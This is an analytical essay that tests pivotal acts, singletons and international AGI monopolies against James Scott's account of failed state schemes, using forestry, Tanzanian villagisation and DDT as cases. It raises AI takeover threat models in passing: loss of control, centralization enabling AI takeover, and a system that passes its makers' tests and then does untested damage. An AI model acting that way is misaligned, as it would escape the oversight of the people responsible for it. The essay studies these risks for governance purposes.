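# Judging pivotal acts, singletons and international AI monopolies by James Scott's account of failed state schemes

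## The AI plans, and why they are compared with failed state schemes

A designed endgame is a plan that fixes in advance how the arrival of very powerful artificial intelligence (AI) will end, and who will control it. Some of these plans rely on one decisive act by a small team. Others would set a single authority over the world, or give one project a monopoly on developing the most advanced systems. Their supporters expect AI to become dangerous soon, and they doubt that today's competing companies and governments will handle it well. Some critics of concentrated control over AI draw on *Seeing Like a State* (1998), in which the political scientist James C. Scott explained why many well-meant state schemes of the twentieth century, such as Soviet collective farming, ended in disaster. How well the comparison holds depends on the details of each plan and of Scott's account, and on what would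 happen if nobody carried out any plan.

### Terms, and the state of the technology

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do essentially all economically useful intellectual work that people do. Superintelligence is AI far more capable than the best humans in nearly every field. AGI might soon lead to superintelligence if there is an intelligence explosion, a rapid rise in AI capability in which AI systems do AI research and produce better systems, which then do better research. In the second *International AI Safety Report*, a review of the science written with guidance from over 100 experts, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) write that progress up to 2030 could plausibly slow, continue at its recent rate, or accelerate dramatically if AI begins to speed up AI research.

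Alignment means making an AI system pursue the goals its developers intend. Compute is the chips and processing used to train and run AI. A frontier training run is the computation that produces one of the most capable models of its time, and its size is usually given in FLOP, or single arithmetic operations. The largest runs probably passed 10^26 FLOP in 2025, according to the legal news site Inside Privacy's summary of the safety report. A run produces the model's weights, a file containing a very long list of numbers that determine how the model behaves. A thief with a copy of the weights and enough chips can run the model without paying for its training, so most plans for controlling AI have to specify who holds the weights and how they guard them.

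The plans concern AI systems much more capable than current ones. In 2025, leading systems performed at gold-medal level on questions from the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for top school-age mathematicians. In February 2026, Bengio and colleagues reported that AI agents could reliably complete some programming tasks that take a person about half an hour, up from under ten minutes a year earlier. As of December 2026, that figure is out of date, and the strongest public models often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more.

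### What the planners fear

*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (Barnett and Scher, 2025) gives a fairly complete list of the fears: people could lose control of AI systems, malicious or careless people could misuse them, great powers could go to war over them, and the world could lock in something harmful, such as a stable global dictatorship. Barnett and Scher work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that has studied the dangers of smarter-than-human AI for two decades. They think building superintelligence soon would by default lead to loss of control, and then probably to human extinction. Bengio and colleagues are more guarded. They write that some AI risks are already causing documented harm, while others remain uncertain but could be severe.

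The case for a designed endgame starts from competition. Several companies are openly trying to build AI that outperforms people at most intellectual work, and each has a reason to hurry because a cautious company may fall behind its rivals. If a single unsafe system could cause a worldwide catastrophe, the risk depends on the number of developers as well as the care each one takes. Suppose each of *n* developers independently has a chance *p* of releasing such a system. The chance that at least one does is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*, which is about 40% for ten developers at 5% each. These figures are invented, and real developers' mistakes would not be independent, since they use similar methods and copy one another. Still, the formula shows why a monopoly appeals to people with these fears, since it would reduce *n* to one.

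A critic can object that *p* may not stay at 5% when one project has no rivals to expose its errors and answers to few outsiders. In the example, the monopoly loses its whole advantage if its own chance of disaster rises to 40%. Ngo (2025) gave a similar warning in *Third-wave AI safety needs sociopolitical thinking*, a talk to people who work on AI safety. In a list of harms that their movement might do by accident, he included the possibility that centralizing power over AI could itself create the conditions for an AI takeover. The passage was deliberately provocative, and he did not work out how likely this was.

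The other fear is that an AI developer with a large enough lead might be able to dominate everyone else, even if its systems work exactly as intended. According to a note in *The International AGI Project Series* (2026), a set of working papers from the research group Forethought, a large intelligence explosion could turn the first project to build AGI into a de facto world government, without anyone having set out to found one. For people who find this plausible, leaving matters alone lets power concentrate and leaves to chance who ends up holding it.

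### Four kinds of plan

A pivotal act is a single action, usually done with a powerful AI, that prevents anyone else from building a catastrophic one. A small team would build a system just capable enough for the task and use it once, to give the world more time. The team would not need anyone else to agree beforehand, which is why the idea appeals to some people and the main reason it alarms others.

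A singleton is a world order with a single decision-making agency at the top that can prevent threats to its authority. The agency might be a government, a committee or an AI system. Drago and Laine (2025) oppose the idea in *The Use of Knowledge in (AGI) Society*. They believe that the most ambitious AI companies are aiming for a singleton, but give no evidence about any particular company.

An international AI monopoly is a joint project of several states, with the sole right to develop the most advanced AI. Forethought has sketched a version called "Intelsat for AGI", after the international organisation that set up the first global satellite communications network. The United States would run the project day to day, and the other members would have real influence over a few decisions.

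National and allied projects follow the same logic with fewer members. In 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises the American Congress, urged a "Manhattan Project-like program" to acquire AGI. *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* (2025) quotes that recommendation and examines how a single project under direct government control might be made less dangerous. In the fullest version, which Barnett and Scher call the US National Project, the American government races to build advanced AI and then takes unilateral control of AI development everywhere. A project that achieved this would be close to a singleton.

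### Muddling through

The usual alternative is muddling through, in which many actors adjust step by step and no one designs the outcome. It can include rules. Bengio and colleagues counted 12 companies that published or updated frameworks in 2025 for managing the risks of their most capable models. Most such measures were voluntary, and a few jurisdictions had begun to make some of them law. A company can revise its framework after an accident, a legislature can amend a bad statute, and a country can copy policies that seem to work elsewhere.

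The same report describes an "evidence dilemma". AI systems improve quickly while evidence about their risks arrives slowly, so governments that act early may entrench measures that do not work, and governments that wait may leave people exposed to serious harm. The two camps differ in the mistakes they expect. People who favour muddling through think most will be small enough to correct, while people who favour a designed endgame expect at least one that nobody can correct. Barnett and Scher take the second view. They have seen no credible account of how a lightly regulated industry stays stable in the long run, and they expect governments to step in once AI matters enough to armies and economies. The prospect of government intervention should worry supporters of muddling through, because step-by-step adjustment under pressure could itself end in a national project.

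Some proposals fall between the two. Barnett and Scher want governments to build an "Off Switch", the technical, legal and institutional means to stop dangerous AI development, and eventually to use it for a worldwide halt. Such a halt would need global monitoring and enforcement, as a monopoly would. But the proposal leaves open who builds advanced AI afterwards and on what terms, and Barnett and Scher list "not a complete strategy" among its drawbacks.

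### Scott, and why critics reach for his book

James C. Scott (1936–2024) was an American political scientist and anthropologist who taught for most of his career at Yale and wrote mainly about peasants and the states that ruled them. In *Seeing Like a State* he asked why so many schemes to improve human life had gone so badly wrong. He opened with forestry in Prussia and Saxony, where from the late eighteenth century officials came to see their forests chiefly as a source of timber, and foresters replaced mixed woodland with rows of a single species, often Norway spruce. The first crop was a commercial triumph, but a crop could take eighty years to mature, and the biological damage became obvious only in the second round of planting. Scott found the same narrow view in planned cities, collective farms and forced resettlement. He traced the worst disasters to four conditions acting together,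 one of which was an authoritarian state. He denied that he was making a general case against planning or the state.

The book suits critics of AI plans because it explains how intelligent people with good intentions can do enormous harm when they have too much power and too little information. The economist Glen Weyl made the connection early, in *Why I Am Not A Technocrat* (2019). He called the book perhaps the definitive treatment of technocracy, by which he meant leaving most of government to experts trained in formal methods. He argued that such methods always omit something important, and that if the public may judge only the final results, nobody will reconsider the design until a disaster happens. Applying this to AI alignment, he argued that a small group of experts cannot solve the problem on its own terms if some of the knowledge needed to define a good outcome cannot be put into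 the group's formal language. He compared the project to a "genius dictator alignment problem", in which people ask how to make a brilliant dictator benevolent when they should ask how to avoid having one.

Much of the later dispute depends on that comparison. Weyl read the alignment researchers as accepting the dictator. Many of them would reply that they are only predicting that somebody will build a system with that kind of power, whether or not anyone approves. Weyl's objection is very strong if that prediction is wrong. If it is right, he needs to explain how the social institutions he proposes for keeping power dispersed would survive the arrival of such a system. The blogger Scott Alexander, who had reviewed Scott's book warmly in *Book Review* (2017), answered Weyl on different grounds in *Contra Weyl On Technocracy*. He declined to defend technocracy by that name but defended evidence-based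 policy, and suggested that the two labels may describe much the same thing with different degrees of approval.

Others have brought Scott's argument closer to the AI plans. Drago and Laine cite him to support the claim that populations resist when central planners try to make them visible and countable, and they expect a singleton to meet the same resistance. *Commons-Governed Artificial Intelligence* (2026) uses him to argue that decision rights spread over many centres can succeed where a single planning centre cannot. The essay *High Modernism made our world* applies "high modernism", his term for excessive faith in rational design, to Facebook's attempt to connect the world through algorithms. Applying the term to a company is consistent with Scott's view that large-scale capitalism simplified and standardized the world as much as states did.

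### Three questions that often run together

A critic who says a plan sounds like Soviet collectivization may mean that it resembles the failed schemes, that it would fail, or that it is worse than the alternatives, and each of these claims needs its own evidence.

Resemblance is the easiest to establish, because it takes only a clear statement of what the failed schemes had in common and a careful reading of the plan. But Scott set out to explain disasters, so his cases cannot show how often schemes with the same features succeed. A strong resemblance is a reason to check the plan for the weakness that ruined the earlier schemes, but the plan may not have it.

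To show that a plan would fail, a critic has to say what would break, why, and what counts as failure. Drago and Laine argue that a singleton could not gather enough knowledge to run the world well, but concede in a footnote that a ruler can take over the world without being able to run it well, as many governments have held a territory while mismanaging it. Such a singleton would succeed on its own terms if it stayed in power and kept rivals from building dangerous AI, even though it would fail the people living under it. Most of Scott's evidence is about failing the people in this way, and a planner whose only aim is to prevent extinction might accept a good deal of that failure.

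The comparison with alternatives can overturn the answers to both other questions. A plan with poor prospects may still be the best one available. If muddling through would probably work, even a plan that would probably work may not be worth its risks. Writers on AI also use different baselines. Forethought argues that its Intelsat plan would significantly reduce catastrophic risk compared with a project run by the United States alone, but this comparison doesn't help a reader who hopes to avoid both. *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* warns that a careless central project could damage national security more than leaving things as they are.

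Barnett and Scher are unusual in rating several futures side by side. Besides the halt, the national project and a lightly regulated industry, they consider a world in which countries threaten sabotage to hold back each other's AI projects.

| Scenario | Loss of control | Misuse | War | Harmful lock-in |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Off Switch and halt | Low | Low | Low | Medium |
| US National Project | High | Low | High | High |
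| Light regulation, much as now | High | High | Medium | Medium |
| Threat of sabotage | Medium | Low | High | Medium |

These ratings are the two authors' own judgements, and their institute campaigns for the option they rate best. Still, although they are very afraid of uncontrolled competition, they rate the national project better than light regulation only on misuse, and worse on war and lock-in. They list the difficulty of achieving a halt as a separate drawback, so a reader who thinks a halt unlikely could accept every rating and still rank the options differently.

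## Turning Scott's account into a test

Scott wanted to explain why some states attempted enormous schemes that ended in mass suffering, and why the schemes did so badly at their own goals of growing food or housing people. He explained the suffering by four conditions that had to occur together, and the poor results by an argument about practical knowledge. A test for new plans needs both explanations, because a plan can fail at great expense without hurting many people.

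### The four elements

Scott began with the administrative ordering of nature and society, meaning the simplifications that let officials see and handle what they govern. Examples include censuses, standard measures and cadastral maps, which record who owns which land. Scott called the result legibility. He compared it to a modern beehive, whose vertical frames let a keeper inspect the colony and take some honey without destroying the nest, which keepers of straw hives often did. A land map also changes what it records, because the law enforces the ownership that the map shows. Legibility lets a state carry out large projects. Scott thought it ordinary and necessary, since governments need it for poor relief as much as for rounding up minorities.

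High modernism supplies the desire, since its believers wanted experts to redesign production, settlement and even human nature. Scott thought they borrowed the authority of science but not its scepticism. He did not consider their faith dangerous in itself, and wrote that it could spur reform where planners had to negotiate with organised citizens.

An authoritarian state willing to use its full coercive power provides the determination to carry out the scheme, and a civil society too weak to resist provides what Scott called the levelled ground on which to build. War, revolution and economic collapse tend to produce both conditions, because a crisis that justifies emergency powers also weakens the groups that might object.

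Scott wrote that all four elements are necessary for a "full-fledged disaster". If he is right, a scheme that lacks one of them should not end in the worst way, but a scheme that has all four will not necessarily do so. He was less strict about the number than later readers have been. His third chapter lists only three elements because it combines administrative ordering and high modernism. The economist Paul Seabright condensed the thesis further in his *London Review of Books* review of *Seeing Like a State*. On his reading, the people who ran states came to believe that whatever looked neat must also work, and this belief was most dangerous when an over-strong state faced a weak civil society.

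### Why the schemes failed

Coercion explains why nobody stopped these schemes, but not why they performed so badly. Scott argued that a plan always leaves out things the activity depends on. His example is the work-to-rule strike. When Parisian taxi drivers want to put pressure on the city, they sometimes obey every article of the traffic code, and traffic across the centre comes to a halt. Normal driving depends on habits drivers have developed among themselves, often against the rules. Scott concluded that formal order is parasitic on informal practice, because it needs the practice and cannot create it.

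Scott calls the knowledge in such practice mētis, a word the Greeks used for the cunning of Odysseus. It comes from experience, and nobody can write all of it down. A captain who has crossed an ocean hands the ship over to a local pilot near the harbour, because the pilot knows that port's currents and sandbars. Much of the pilot's knowledge would be useless in another port. He thought mētis mattered most in situations that are similar but never identical and that require quick adjustment, such as farming, firefighting and diplomacy. It matters much less in repetitive clerical work, and hardly at all in a closed formal system such as geometry. How much a plan loses by ignoring mētis therefore depends on the kind of work.

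A planned system can survive if the authorities tolerate practices that their plan left out. Scott cited a study of two East German factories, each of which relied on two employees of modest rank. One improvised repairs and made poor raw materials go further. The other drove around the country in a small car full of soap powder, wine and other goods, bartering for spare parts. The official plan provided for neither job. Where rulers ruthlessly suppressed the informal economy, as in China's Great Leap Forward, Scott thought the result was often ruin and starvation.

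DeLong (1999), in *Seeing One's Intellectual Roots*, pointed out that Friedrich Hayek and other Austrian-school economists had made the same case as Scott against central planning before the Second World War. They argued that the knowledge needed to run an economy is scattered among the people on the spot, and that no planning board can collect it. (Drago and Laine adapted their title from Hayek's essay on the subject.) DeLong, a self-described liberal Keynesian who disagreed with Hayek about a great deal, thought the argument correct and complained that Scott had barely acknowledged where it came from. The overlap strengthens the case somewhat, because Hayek reasoned mainly from economic theory and Scott from the history of particular schemes.

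### German forests

Between about 1765 and 1800, foresters in Prussia and Saxony developed ways to estimate the timber in a whole forest from a sample. Johann Gottlieb Beckmann had assistants walk side by side through a surveyed plot, carrying nails in five colours, one for each size of tree. They marked every tree with a nail of the matching colour, then counted the leftover nails to work out how many trees of each size the plot contained. Mathematicians calculated the wood in a standard tree, and foresters compiled tables from which they could predict yields. Foresters harmed the forest only when they went beyond measuring it, clearing the undergrowth and planting single-species rows to make real forests match the tables.

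Peasants lost grazing, food and medicinal plants. The first spruce crop was very profitable, partly because it grew in soil that the old mixed forest had built up. By one account that Scott quoted, production fell by 20 to 30 per cent over two or three generations of pure spruce. Trees of the same age and species were also more likely to fall together in storms, and they suffered epidemics of specialised pests. German foresters tried to repair the damage by putting up nest boxes for the birds that had lived in hollow trees and by raising ant colonies, which local schoolchildren looked after.

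Scott told this story as a parable, and later historians have complicated it. Jönsson (2024), in *Historical perspectives on forestry science and monocultures*, noted that foresters were warning of disease and poor soil in German monocultures by the 1880s. He also showed that some scientific foresters opposed monocultures on scientific grounds. One was Henrik Hesselman, a Swedish botanist who wanted the highest possible yields and thought the rational way to get them was to mix species and suit the treatment to each site. Hesselman called the pure fir plantations on old beech land in southern Sweden "abominations". He still accepted some drastic methods, and recommended clearcutting in northern forests, where he believed the soil needed it. Hesselman worked in Sweden and began his career after 1900, so his case cannot show that Scott misread eighteenth-century Prussia. But it does support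 Scott's distinction between science and high modernism, since Hesselman shared the German foresters' aim and rejected their uniform design.

### Tanzanian villages

At independence, about 11 million of Tanzania's 12 million rural people lived scattered across the countryside. Julius Nyerere, the country's first president, wanted them to live in villages. He told parliament in 1962 that without villages they could not have tractors, schools, hospitals or clean water. For years he insisted that the moves be voluntary, but the results disappointed him, and in December 1973 he made them compulsory. By 1976 the government had relocated at least five million people. Planning teams had one day to design each village in a 1970 trial campaign in the Dodoma region, and even less in the national campaign. Officials had many old houses burned so that families could not go back.

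Officials preferred sites beside main roads because they could reach them easily, but many of these sites were far from water and firewood. Roughly 60 per cent of the new villages stood on semi-arid land unsuitable for permanent farming. Some farmers whose methods depended on fields that flooded every year had to move to poor soil on higher ground. Others now lived too far from their crops to protect them from pests. Tanzania needed huge food imports from 1973 to 1975, and Nyerere said the money spent on them would have bought a cow for every family.

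The villages were not the only cause. State marketing boards paid so little that farmers had hardly any reason to grow food for sale. The volume of imports rose fivefold, but changes in prices and exchange rates made their cost rise thirtyfold. Scott still thought that more time and skill would not have saved the campaign, because no government could have gathered the knowledge behind so many local arrangements.

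The Ruvuma Development Association offers some support for that view. Young local activists had begun to build its fifteen communal villages in 1960, well before the national policy. Neighbouring villages envied its school and its milling cooperative, and Nyerere held up one of its villages as a model. When officials ordered every family to grow an acre of tobacco, the villagers protested that the crop was laborious and unprofitable. In 1968 the ruling party banned the association and seized its assets. The villages had attracted a lot of outside money, so nobody can say how sound their businesses were. But the villagers had voluntarily adopted the cooperative life that the government later tried to impose by force.

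### What held other schemes back

Most high-modernist schemes never went this far, and Scott credited liberal democracies with three barriers against them. First, people in such countries believe in a private sphere that officials may not enter, and planners either share the belief or fear the reaction if they ignore it. Second, governments learned from liberal economics that an economy is too complex for any ruler to manage in detail. The third barrier, and by far the most important in Scott's view, is a working representative government. He drew on the economist Amartya Sen's argument that elections and a free press prevent famines, because rulers who would not go hungry themselves can still lose office over one. A planner who has to face voters must likewise take some account of local opinion.

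Scott opposed planning that leaves no room for local knowledge, but he did not reject planning as such, or even high-modernist ideology. He granted that the societies planners wanted to replace were often so unjust that almost anything seemed preferable, and that everyone alive has benefited from some high-modernist schemes. He also did not recommend free markets as the cure, because he argued that markets too depend on habits of trust they cannot create. So his book does not directly support rejecting every central plan for AI, or leaving the matter to competing companies.

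### Four questions for any plan

Scott gave planners a few rules of thumb, such as taking small steps, but no method for scoring a plan. The four questions below adapt his account into such a method. The question of what a plan must make legible covers administrative ordering, and the question of its blueprint's certainty covers high modernism. The question of who can stop the plan covers both the authoritarian state and the weak civil society, because each takes away someone's power to refuse. The question about bypassed knowledge and consent comes from Scott's explanation of why the schemes performed badly.

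| Question | Low score | Middling score | High score |
|---|---|---|---|
| What must it make legible? | Facts already on record, or facts about a few organisations | One kind of activity, through new registration or inspection | Most of what a population does, or people and things that officials have rearranged in order to count them |
| How certain is its blueprint? | Planners try it on a small scale and say what result would make them drop it | The aim is fixed, but methods change with results | Planners treat the design as settled and blame bad results on resistance or poor execution |
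| Who can stop it? | Courts, voters or the people affected can halt it | Outsiders can delay it or win concessions | Only its leaders, and objectors risk punishment |
| Whose knowledge and consent does it bypass? | Almost nobody's: those who do the work and live with the results help design it and may refuse | Planners use some of these people's knowledge, but many must comply | Planners dismiss or never seek these people's knowledge, and nobody may refuse |

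Adding up the scores would misrepresent Scott. If the worst outcome requires every element, a single low score on one of the first three questions can outweigh high scores on all the others. Confident planners in a highly legible society may waste a great deal of money, but a parliament that can cancel their plan should prevent a catastrophe. A high score for bypassed knowledge makes a plan likely to perform badly even in a democracy, because elected planners can be as ignorant as tyrants. In Scott's account, Brazil's planned capital, Brasília, failed its residents for this reason and worked at all only because an unplanned city of workers and migrants grew up around it, but it caused far less suffering than collectivization.

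Two careful people may score the same plan differently, so each score needs a reason that others can dispute. Each score also needs a date, because plans change.

### Trying the questions on two cases

Tanzania's villages and Germany's economy in the First World War are useful to compare because Scott considered the villages a failure and the war economy a remarkable feat of organisation.

| Question | Tanzania, 1967 policy | Tanzania, 1973–76 | German war economy |
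|---|---|---|---|
| Legibility | Middling | High | High |
| Certainty | Middling | High | Middling |
| Who can stop it | Middling | High | Middling |
| Bypassed knowledge and consent | Middling | High | Middling |

The Tanzanian government moved people into villages partly so that it could count and direct them. In its 1978 five-year plan, it praised the villages as places where officials could at last identify everyone able to work. The blueprint was applied so rigidly that a family might have to take down its house and move it fifty feet to line it up with the others. Many officials attributed farmers' reluctance to apathy. Objecting was risky. During the Dodoma campaign, a member of parliament sided with villagers who opposed the enlargement of a communal field, and the authorities barred him from standing again and put him under surveillance. But people could still flee, smuggle and work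 slowly. Scott thought that this resistance, along with the state's weakness and its unwillingness to use Stalin's methods, made Tanzania's campaign far less destructive than Soviet collectivization. Both campaigns score high on every question, so a three-point scale does not show that difference.

Nyerere's 1967 policy would have scored lower. He imagined a few families moving closer together and others copying them if it worked, and wrote that compulsion could not create socialist communities. But he already accepted that officials might sometimes have to make farmers grow a particular crop for their own good. Over the next six years his goals barely changed, but he changed the method when too few people cooperated. Anyone scoring a voluntary plan should therefore ask what its leaders will do if people decline to join.

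The German war economy is harder to score. Walther Rathenau, an industrial engineer who headed the electrical firm A.E.G., ran the raw materials office and saw that the war effort depended on rationing raw materials and transport. Controls spread to prices and civilian supplies. Germany kept its armies in the field long after most observers had expected it to collapse, and Scott gave Rathenau's planning much of the credit. He also thought this mobilization was the best candidate for the birth of twentieth-century high modernism.

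Legibility was high, because the state came to track materials, transport, labour and household rations. The other scores are middling. The planners had a fixed aim but worked out their methods step by step, and shortages soon exposed many of their mistakes. Germany still had a parliament and trade unions that could win concessions, although the wartime government could usually impose its decisions. The planners worked with industrial firms, whose managers knew how to run factories, but conscripted workers and rationed households had little choice.

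The scores fit the results, but this is weak evidence that the test works. Anyone who scores these cases already knows how they ended, and can easily find rigidity in the failure and flexibility in the success. The success was also partial, since Germany lost the war and its civilians went badly short of food, partly because of the Allied blockade.

A scheme that works can do harm later by making the next planners too sure of themselves. Rathenau expected planning like that of the German war economy to organise society in peacetime, and Lenin took that economy as a prototype for socialism. Scott accepted that a single urgent goal, such as winning a war, may leave no alternative to planning, but these admirers drew a much broader conclusion from a few years of emergency.

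### What resemblance proves

Scott chose failed schemes as his cases, in keeping with his subtitle. He drafted a study of the Tennessee Valley Authority, a large American programme of dams and regional development, but cut it to shorten the book.

Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on new evidence, shows what is missing when a critic has only failures to go on. Let "the pattern" mean a high score on all four questions. Then:

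Posterior odds of failure = prior odds of failure × P(pattern given failure) / P(pattern given success)

Suppose, using invented figures, that 100 of 200 large state schemes failed and that 80 of the failures had the pattern. If only 20 of the 100 successes had it too, the pattern multiplies the odds of failure by 0.8 / 0.2 = 4. The odds rise from 1:1 to 4:1, so a new plan with the pattern has an 80% chance of failing. If 60 of the successes had it, the multiplier is only about 1.33 and the chance of failure about 57%. If 80 did, the pattern doesn't change the odds at all. Scott could have written the same book in all three cases, because the failures are the same in each. The starting odds also matter. If only one scheme in ten fails, a multiplier of 4 raises the chance of failure to about 31%.

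Critics have offered successes that Scott could have included. DeLong asked why he had not opened with English farming, where systematic experiments taught people much about crop rotation and soil nutrients. The online post *a review of seeing like a state in six tweets* cited the Green Revolution, in which new crop varieties from plant breeders such as Norman Borlaug greatly increased harvests. In his review of *Seeing Like a State*, Seabright described a couple in southern France who had never made wine and relied on advice from two professors. A guide compared their first declared vintage, in 1978, to Château Lafite.

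These examples are good evidence against the idea, which some readers take from Scott, that textbook knowledge usually works less well than experience. They do much less to fill the gap in the formula, because most of them don't fit the pattern. The wine-makers were free to stop. Scott credited Britain's agricultural revolution to independent farmers, not the state. The Green Revolution fits better, since governments sponsored much of it, and Scott conceded in a note that state-led plant breeding had produced important new varieties. But a farmer who can decline the new seed is in a very different position from a Tanzanian villager in 1974.

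To estimate the missing number, a historian would need to find schemes that scored high on all four questions and still worked. Public-health campaigns that overrode popular resistance are a plausible place to look. Scott mentioned that prejudice and vested interests often obstructed doctors and engineers who could have saved millions of lives.

If Scott is right that every full disaster has all four elements, P(pattern given disaster) is 1. Suppose, again with invented figures, that 2% of large schemes end in full disaster and that 10% of the others have the pattern. A scheme with the pattern then has about a 17% chance of disaster, and a scheme without it has none. Scott has too few cases to justify a zero, but even if one disaster in twenty lacked the pattern, a scheme without it would have only about a 0.1% chance of disaster. With these figures, finding that a plan lacks one of the elements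 is stronger evidence against disaster than finding all four is evidence for it, provided that the missing element stays missing.

A critic also can't treat four high scores as four separate pieces of evidence. Scott's elements tend to occur together, because a war or a revolution can strengthen rulers and weaken everyone else at the same time. If each high score independently doubled the odds of failure, all four would multiply the odds by 16, but if the elements always occurred together, all four would only double them.

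The numbers also depend on what counts as failure. DeLong noted Scott's observation that collectivization was a success from Stalin's point of view. The collective farms were bad at producing food, and high estimates put the deaths at around ten million. Yet the state gained the power to decide what peasants grew, take much of their grain and end their political independence. It exported 4.8 million tons of grain in 1930 and 5.2 million in 1931, which helped cause the famine that followed. If success is judged by control over the countryside, collectivization counts as a success that had the pattern, which lowers the multiplier.

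## Deciding whether the test applies to plans aimed at a technology

The Soviet and Tanzanian campaigns changed where millions of people lived, what they grew and whom they answered to, whereas the AI plans are mostly about a kind of machine. A planner can therefore accept everything Scott wrote about collective farms and still reject the comparison, because stopping or monopolizing the development of advanced AI would not require anybody to move or to plant different crops.

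### The case against applying it

The best evidence for this objection comes from past restrictions on technology. AI Impacts' *Muddling Along Is More Likely Than Dystopia*, a 2023 essay from a group that researches the future of AI, begins with nuclear power. In 1973 the US Atomic Energy Commission expected nuclear plants to supply 55.8% of the country's electricity by 2000. The actual share has been about 20% since the late 1980s because, according to the essay, regulators kept adding requirements until new plants were no longer profitable. There was no nuclear war, economic collapse or police state, though someone who learned in 1978 how little the industry would build over the next 45 years might have predicted one. Economic growth was probably slower as a result, but the rest of society carried on.

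AI Impacts lists other technologies that laws, taboos or public opposition have held back for decades, including geoengineering and vaccine trials that deliberately infect volunteers. Biological weapons are a less encouraging example, because the Soviet Union kept developing them after signing treaties against doing so.

AI hardware also seems unlike a mixed forest or a village's land customs. Chips are made in identical batches, so officials can count them without simplifying them first. A few companies dominate several stages of the supply chain, and the computing power behind leading models is expensive and fairly easy to track. Training frontier models is a recent activity, so stopping it would not end any long-established way of life.

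These precedents support bans much better than monopolies. American regulators made reactors too expensive to build, but they did not build the most powerful reactor themselves and decide who got the electricity, as a monopoly would. Most of the precedents also cover only about fifty years, so they are weak evidence about permanent arrangements. AI Impacts quotes Nora Belrose and Matthew Barnett (not the Barnett who co-wrote *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*), who fear that enforcing a lasting ban would need a world government or a police state. If they are right, even a plan aimed at a technology would end up controlling people.

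### The case for applying it

Scott wrote about forests as well as villages, and his chapter on industrial farming is even closer to the AI plans because it deals with seeds, machines and chemicals. Much of that chapter is about the United States, where officials did not burn down people's houses.

Between 1947 and 1960, people around the world sprayed the insecticide DDT to kill mosquitoes. Researchers had worked out which doses and conditions would wipe out a mosquito population. The spraying killed the mosquitoes as intended, and malaria fell dramatically. But residues also passed along the food chain, and birds began to lay eggs with fragile shells. Scott thought it significant that the alarm came from outside the research programme, from members of the public who noticed that the songbirds outside their kitchen windows had disappeared. Scientists then traced the cause, and legislators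 banned DDT.

Seeds also had effects that their breeders had not planned. In 1970 a leaf blight destroyed much of the American corn crop. Six hybrids covered 71 per cent of the corn acreage, and most hybrids shared an inherited trait that made them vulnerable to the fungus that caused the blight. Breeders found resistance in a rare Mexican variety, which existed only because generations of farmers had kept growing many kinds of corn. Farmers who switched to hybrids also had to buy seed every year instead of saving it from the harvest, because plants grown from a hybrid's seed do not reliably keep its traits.

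Scott acknowledged that the loans, subsidies and research that favoured this kind of farming were nothing like the shock of collectivization, but he thought they could transform a landscape over the long run. He criticizes large firms as well as states, though a firm's simplifications have to make money. His subtitle refers to schemes "to improve the human condition". Horning, in *The slovenly wilderness*, doubts that this is why anyone is developing AI and thinks the aim is to keep capitalism viable. That may be true of the companies, but people who propose a designed endgame claim to act for humanity, so the subtitle fits them well enough.

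The farming examples support only half of the test. Pesticides and hybrid seeds caused trouble because experts left things out, which is how Scott explains why schemes perform badly. But they did not cause mass deaths on the scale of collectivization, and the use of DDT ended because the public could complain and the legislature could act. These examples are a reason to expect harmful surprises, rather than a famine, from a plan that touches only a technology. With very powerful AI, though, the surprise could itself be the catastrophe. A system that passed every test its makers had devised, then did damage they had not thought to test for, would repeat the pattern of DDT, and people might not have years to notice and legislate.

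AI is also more closely tied to social life than a pesticide is. *Large AI models are cultural and social technologies* (Farrell, Gopnik and colleagues, 2025) argues that people misunderstand large models when they discuss them as intelligent agents. Henry Farrell and Cosma Shalizi, who wrote that paper with two others, compare AI with markets and bureaucracies in *AI as Social Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute). Markets and bureaucracies also reduce complicated lives to summaries so that millions of strangers can deal with one another. On that view, a plan for who controls AI resembles a plan for who controls the civil service, and Scott's questions clearly apply.

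Both authors scorn talk of AGI, so they would reject the premise of most designed endgames. Their doubts about AI agents look weak now that models often finish a day's worth of software work. But the comparison with bureaucracy does not depend on those doubts, and it matters more if AI systems take over more of the work of governing. They quote Dean Ball, the main drafter of the Trump administration's AI Action Plan, who expected executives to be able to command up to millions of obedient AI agents. Ball noted that this technology was arriving just as Republicans were advancing the theory that a president has absolute command of the executive branch.

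In Scott's cases, people had to carry out the orders, and some of them stalled or sided with the villagers. Obedient software would remove that check. Farrell and Shalizi reply that officials spend much of their time weighing goals that have no common measure, such as wartime production and civilian needs, and that optimization cannot settle such conflicts. If they are right, a perfectly obedient staff would carry out a leader's bad orders more faithfully.

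Developing AI is a social practice too. Farrell and Shalizi liken the work of getting large models to perform well to alchemy, because so much of it is not yet reproducible technique. A plan that moved this work into one institution would change the way many researchers work and what they can learn from one another, even if no chips were moved.

### Three targets

The two sides are partly talking about different things. A plan for AI can act on the artefact, meaning the chips, weights and training runs, or on the people who make and use AI. It can also act on the resulting society by determining what the technology does and for whom. Two contrasting plans show how much the effects on these targets can differ.

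A ban on one kind of training run, by itself, drastically restricts the technology but can have mild effects elsewhere. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, includes a ban on training runs above 10^24 FLOP. That is a third of the computation used to train DeepSeek-V3, a model near the state of the art in August 2025, and less than a hundredth of that used in the largest runs of that year. Companies at the frontier would have to stop their main activity, but most other people would notice little at first. Monitoring would begin at 10^22 FLOP, enough to occupy sixteen H100s, a type of AI chip, for about a week. According to the draft, hobbyists are unlikely to cross that line by accident. People could also keep using models whose weights were already public, because the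 draft identifies no feasible way to prevent it.

Besides banning large runs, the full draft restricts research into better algorithms, because the drafters judged their computing limits safe only for the algorithms of mid-2025. It would also let inspectors examine the data used in monitored runs, subject to restrictions. A government can enforce a limit on computing mostly by watching machines, but a limit on research applies to what people study, so the draft affects the people who make AI considerably more than the ban on large runs would alone.

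A project that builds superintelligence and controls how it is used could run on ordinary data centres and employ the same kinds of engineers as today's companies. Its effect on society could still be enormous, because the people in charge of the system might decide which jobs remain, which policies a government can carry out and who wins a war. The project might become the de facto world government that Forethought describes, even if nobody planned it.

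| Target | Bare ban on large training runs | Project that builds superintelligence and decides its uses |
|---|---|---|
| The artefact | Extreme: nobody may build a whole class of models | Mild: much the same chips and methods as before |
| People who make and use AI | Middling: frontier developers must stop, but most users carry on | Middling if rivals may continue, extreme if they must stop or join |
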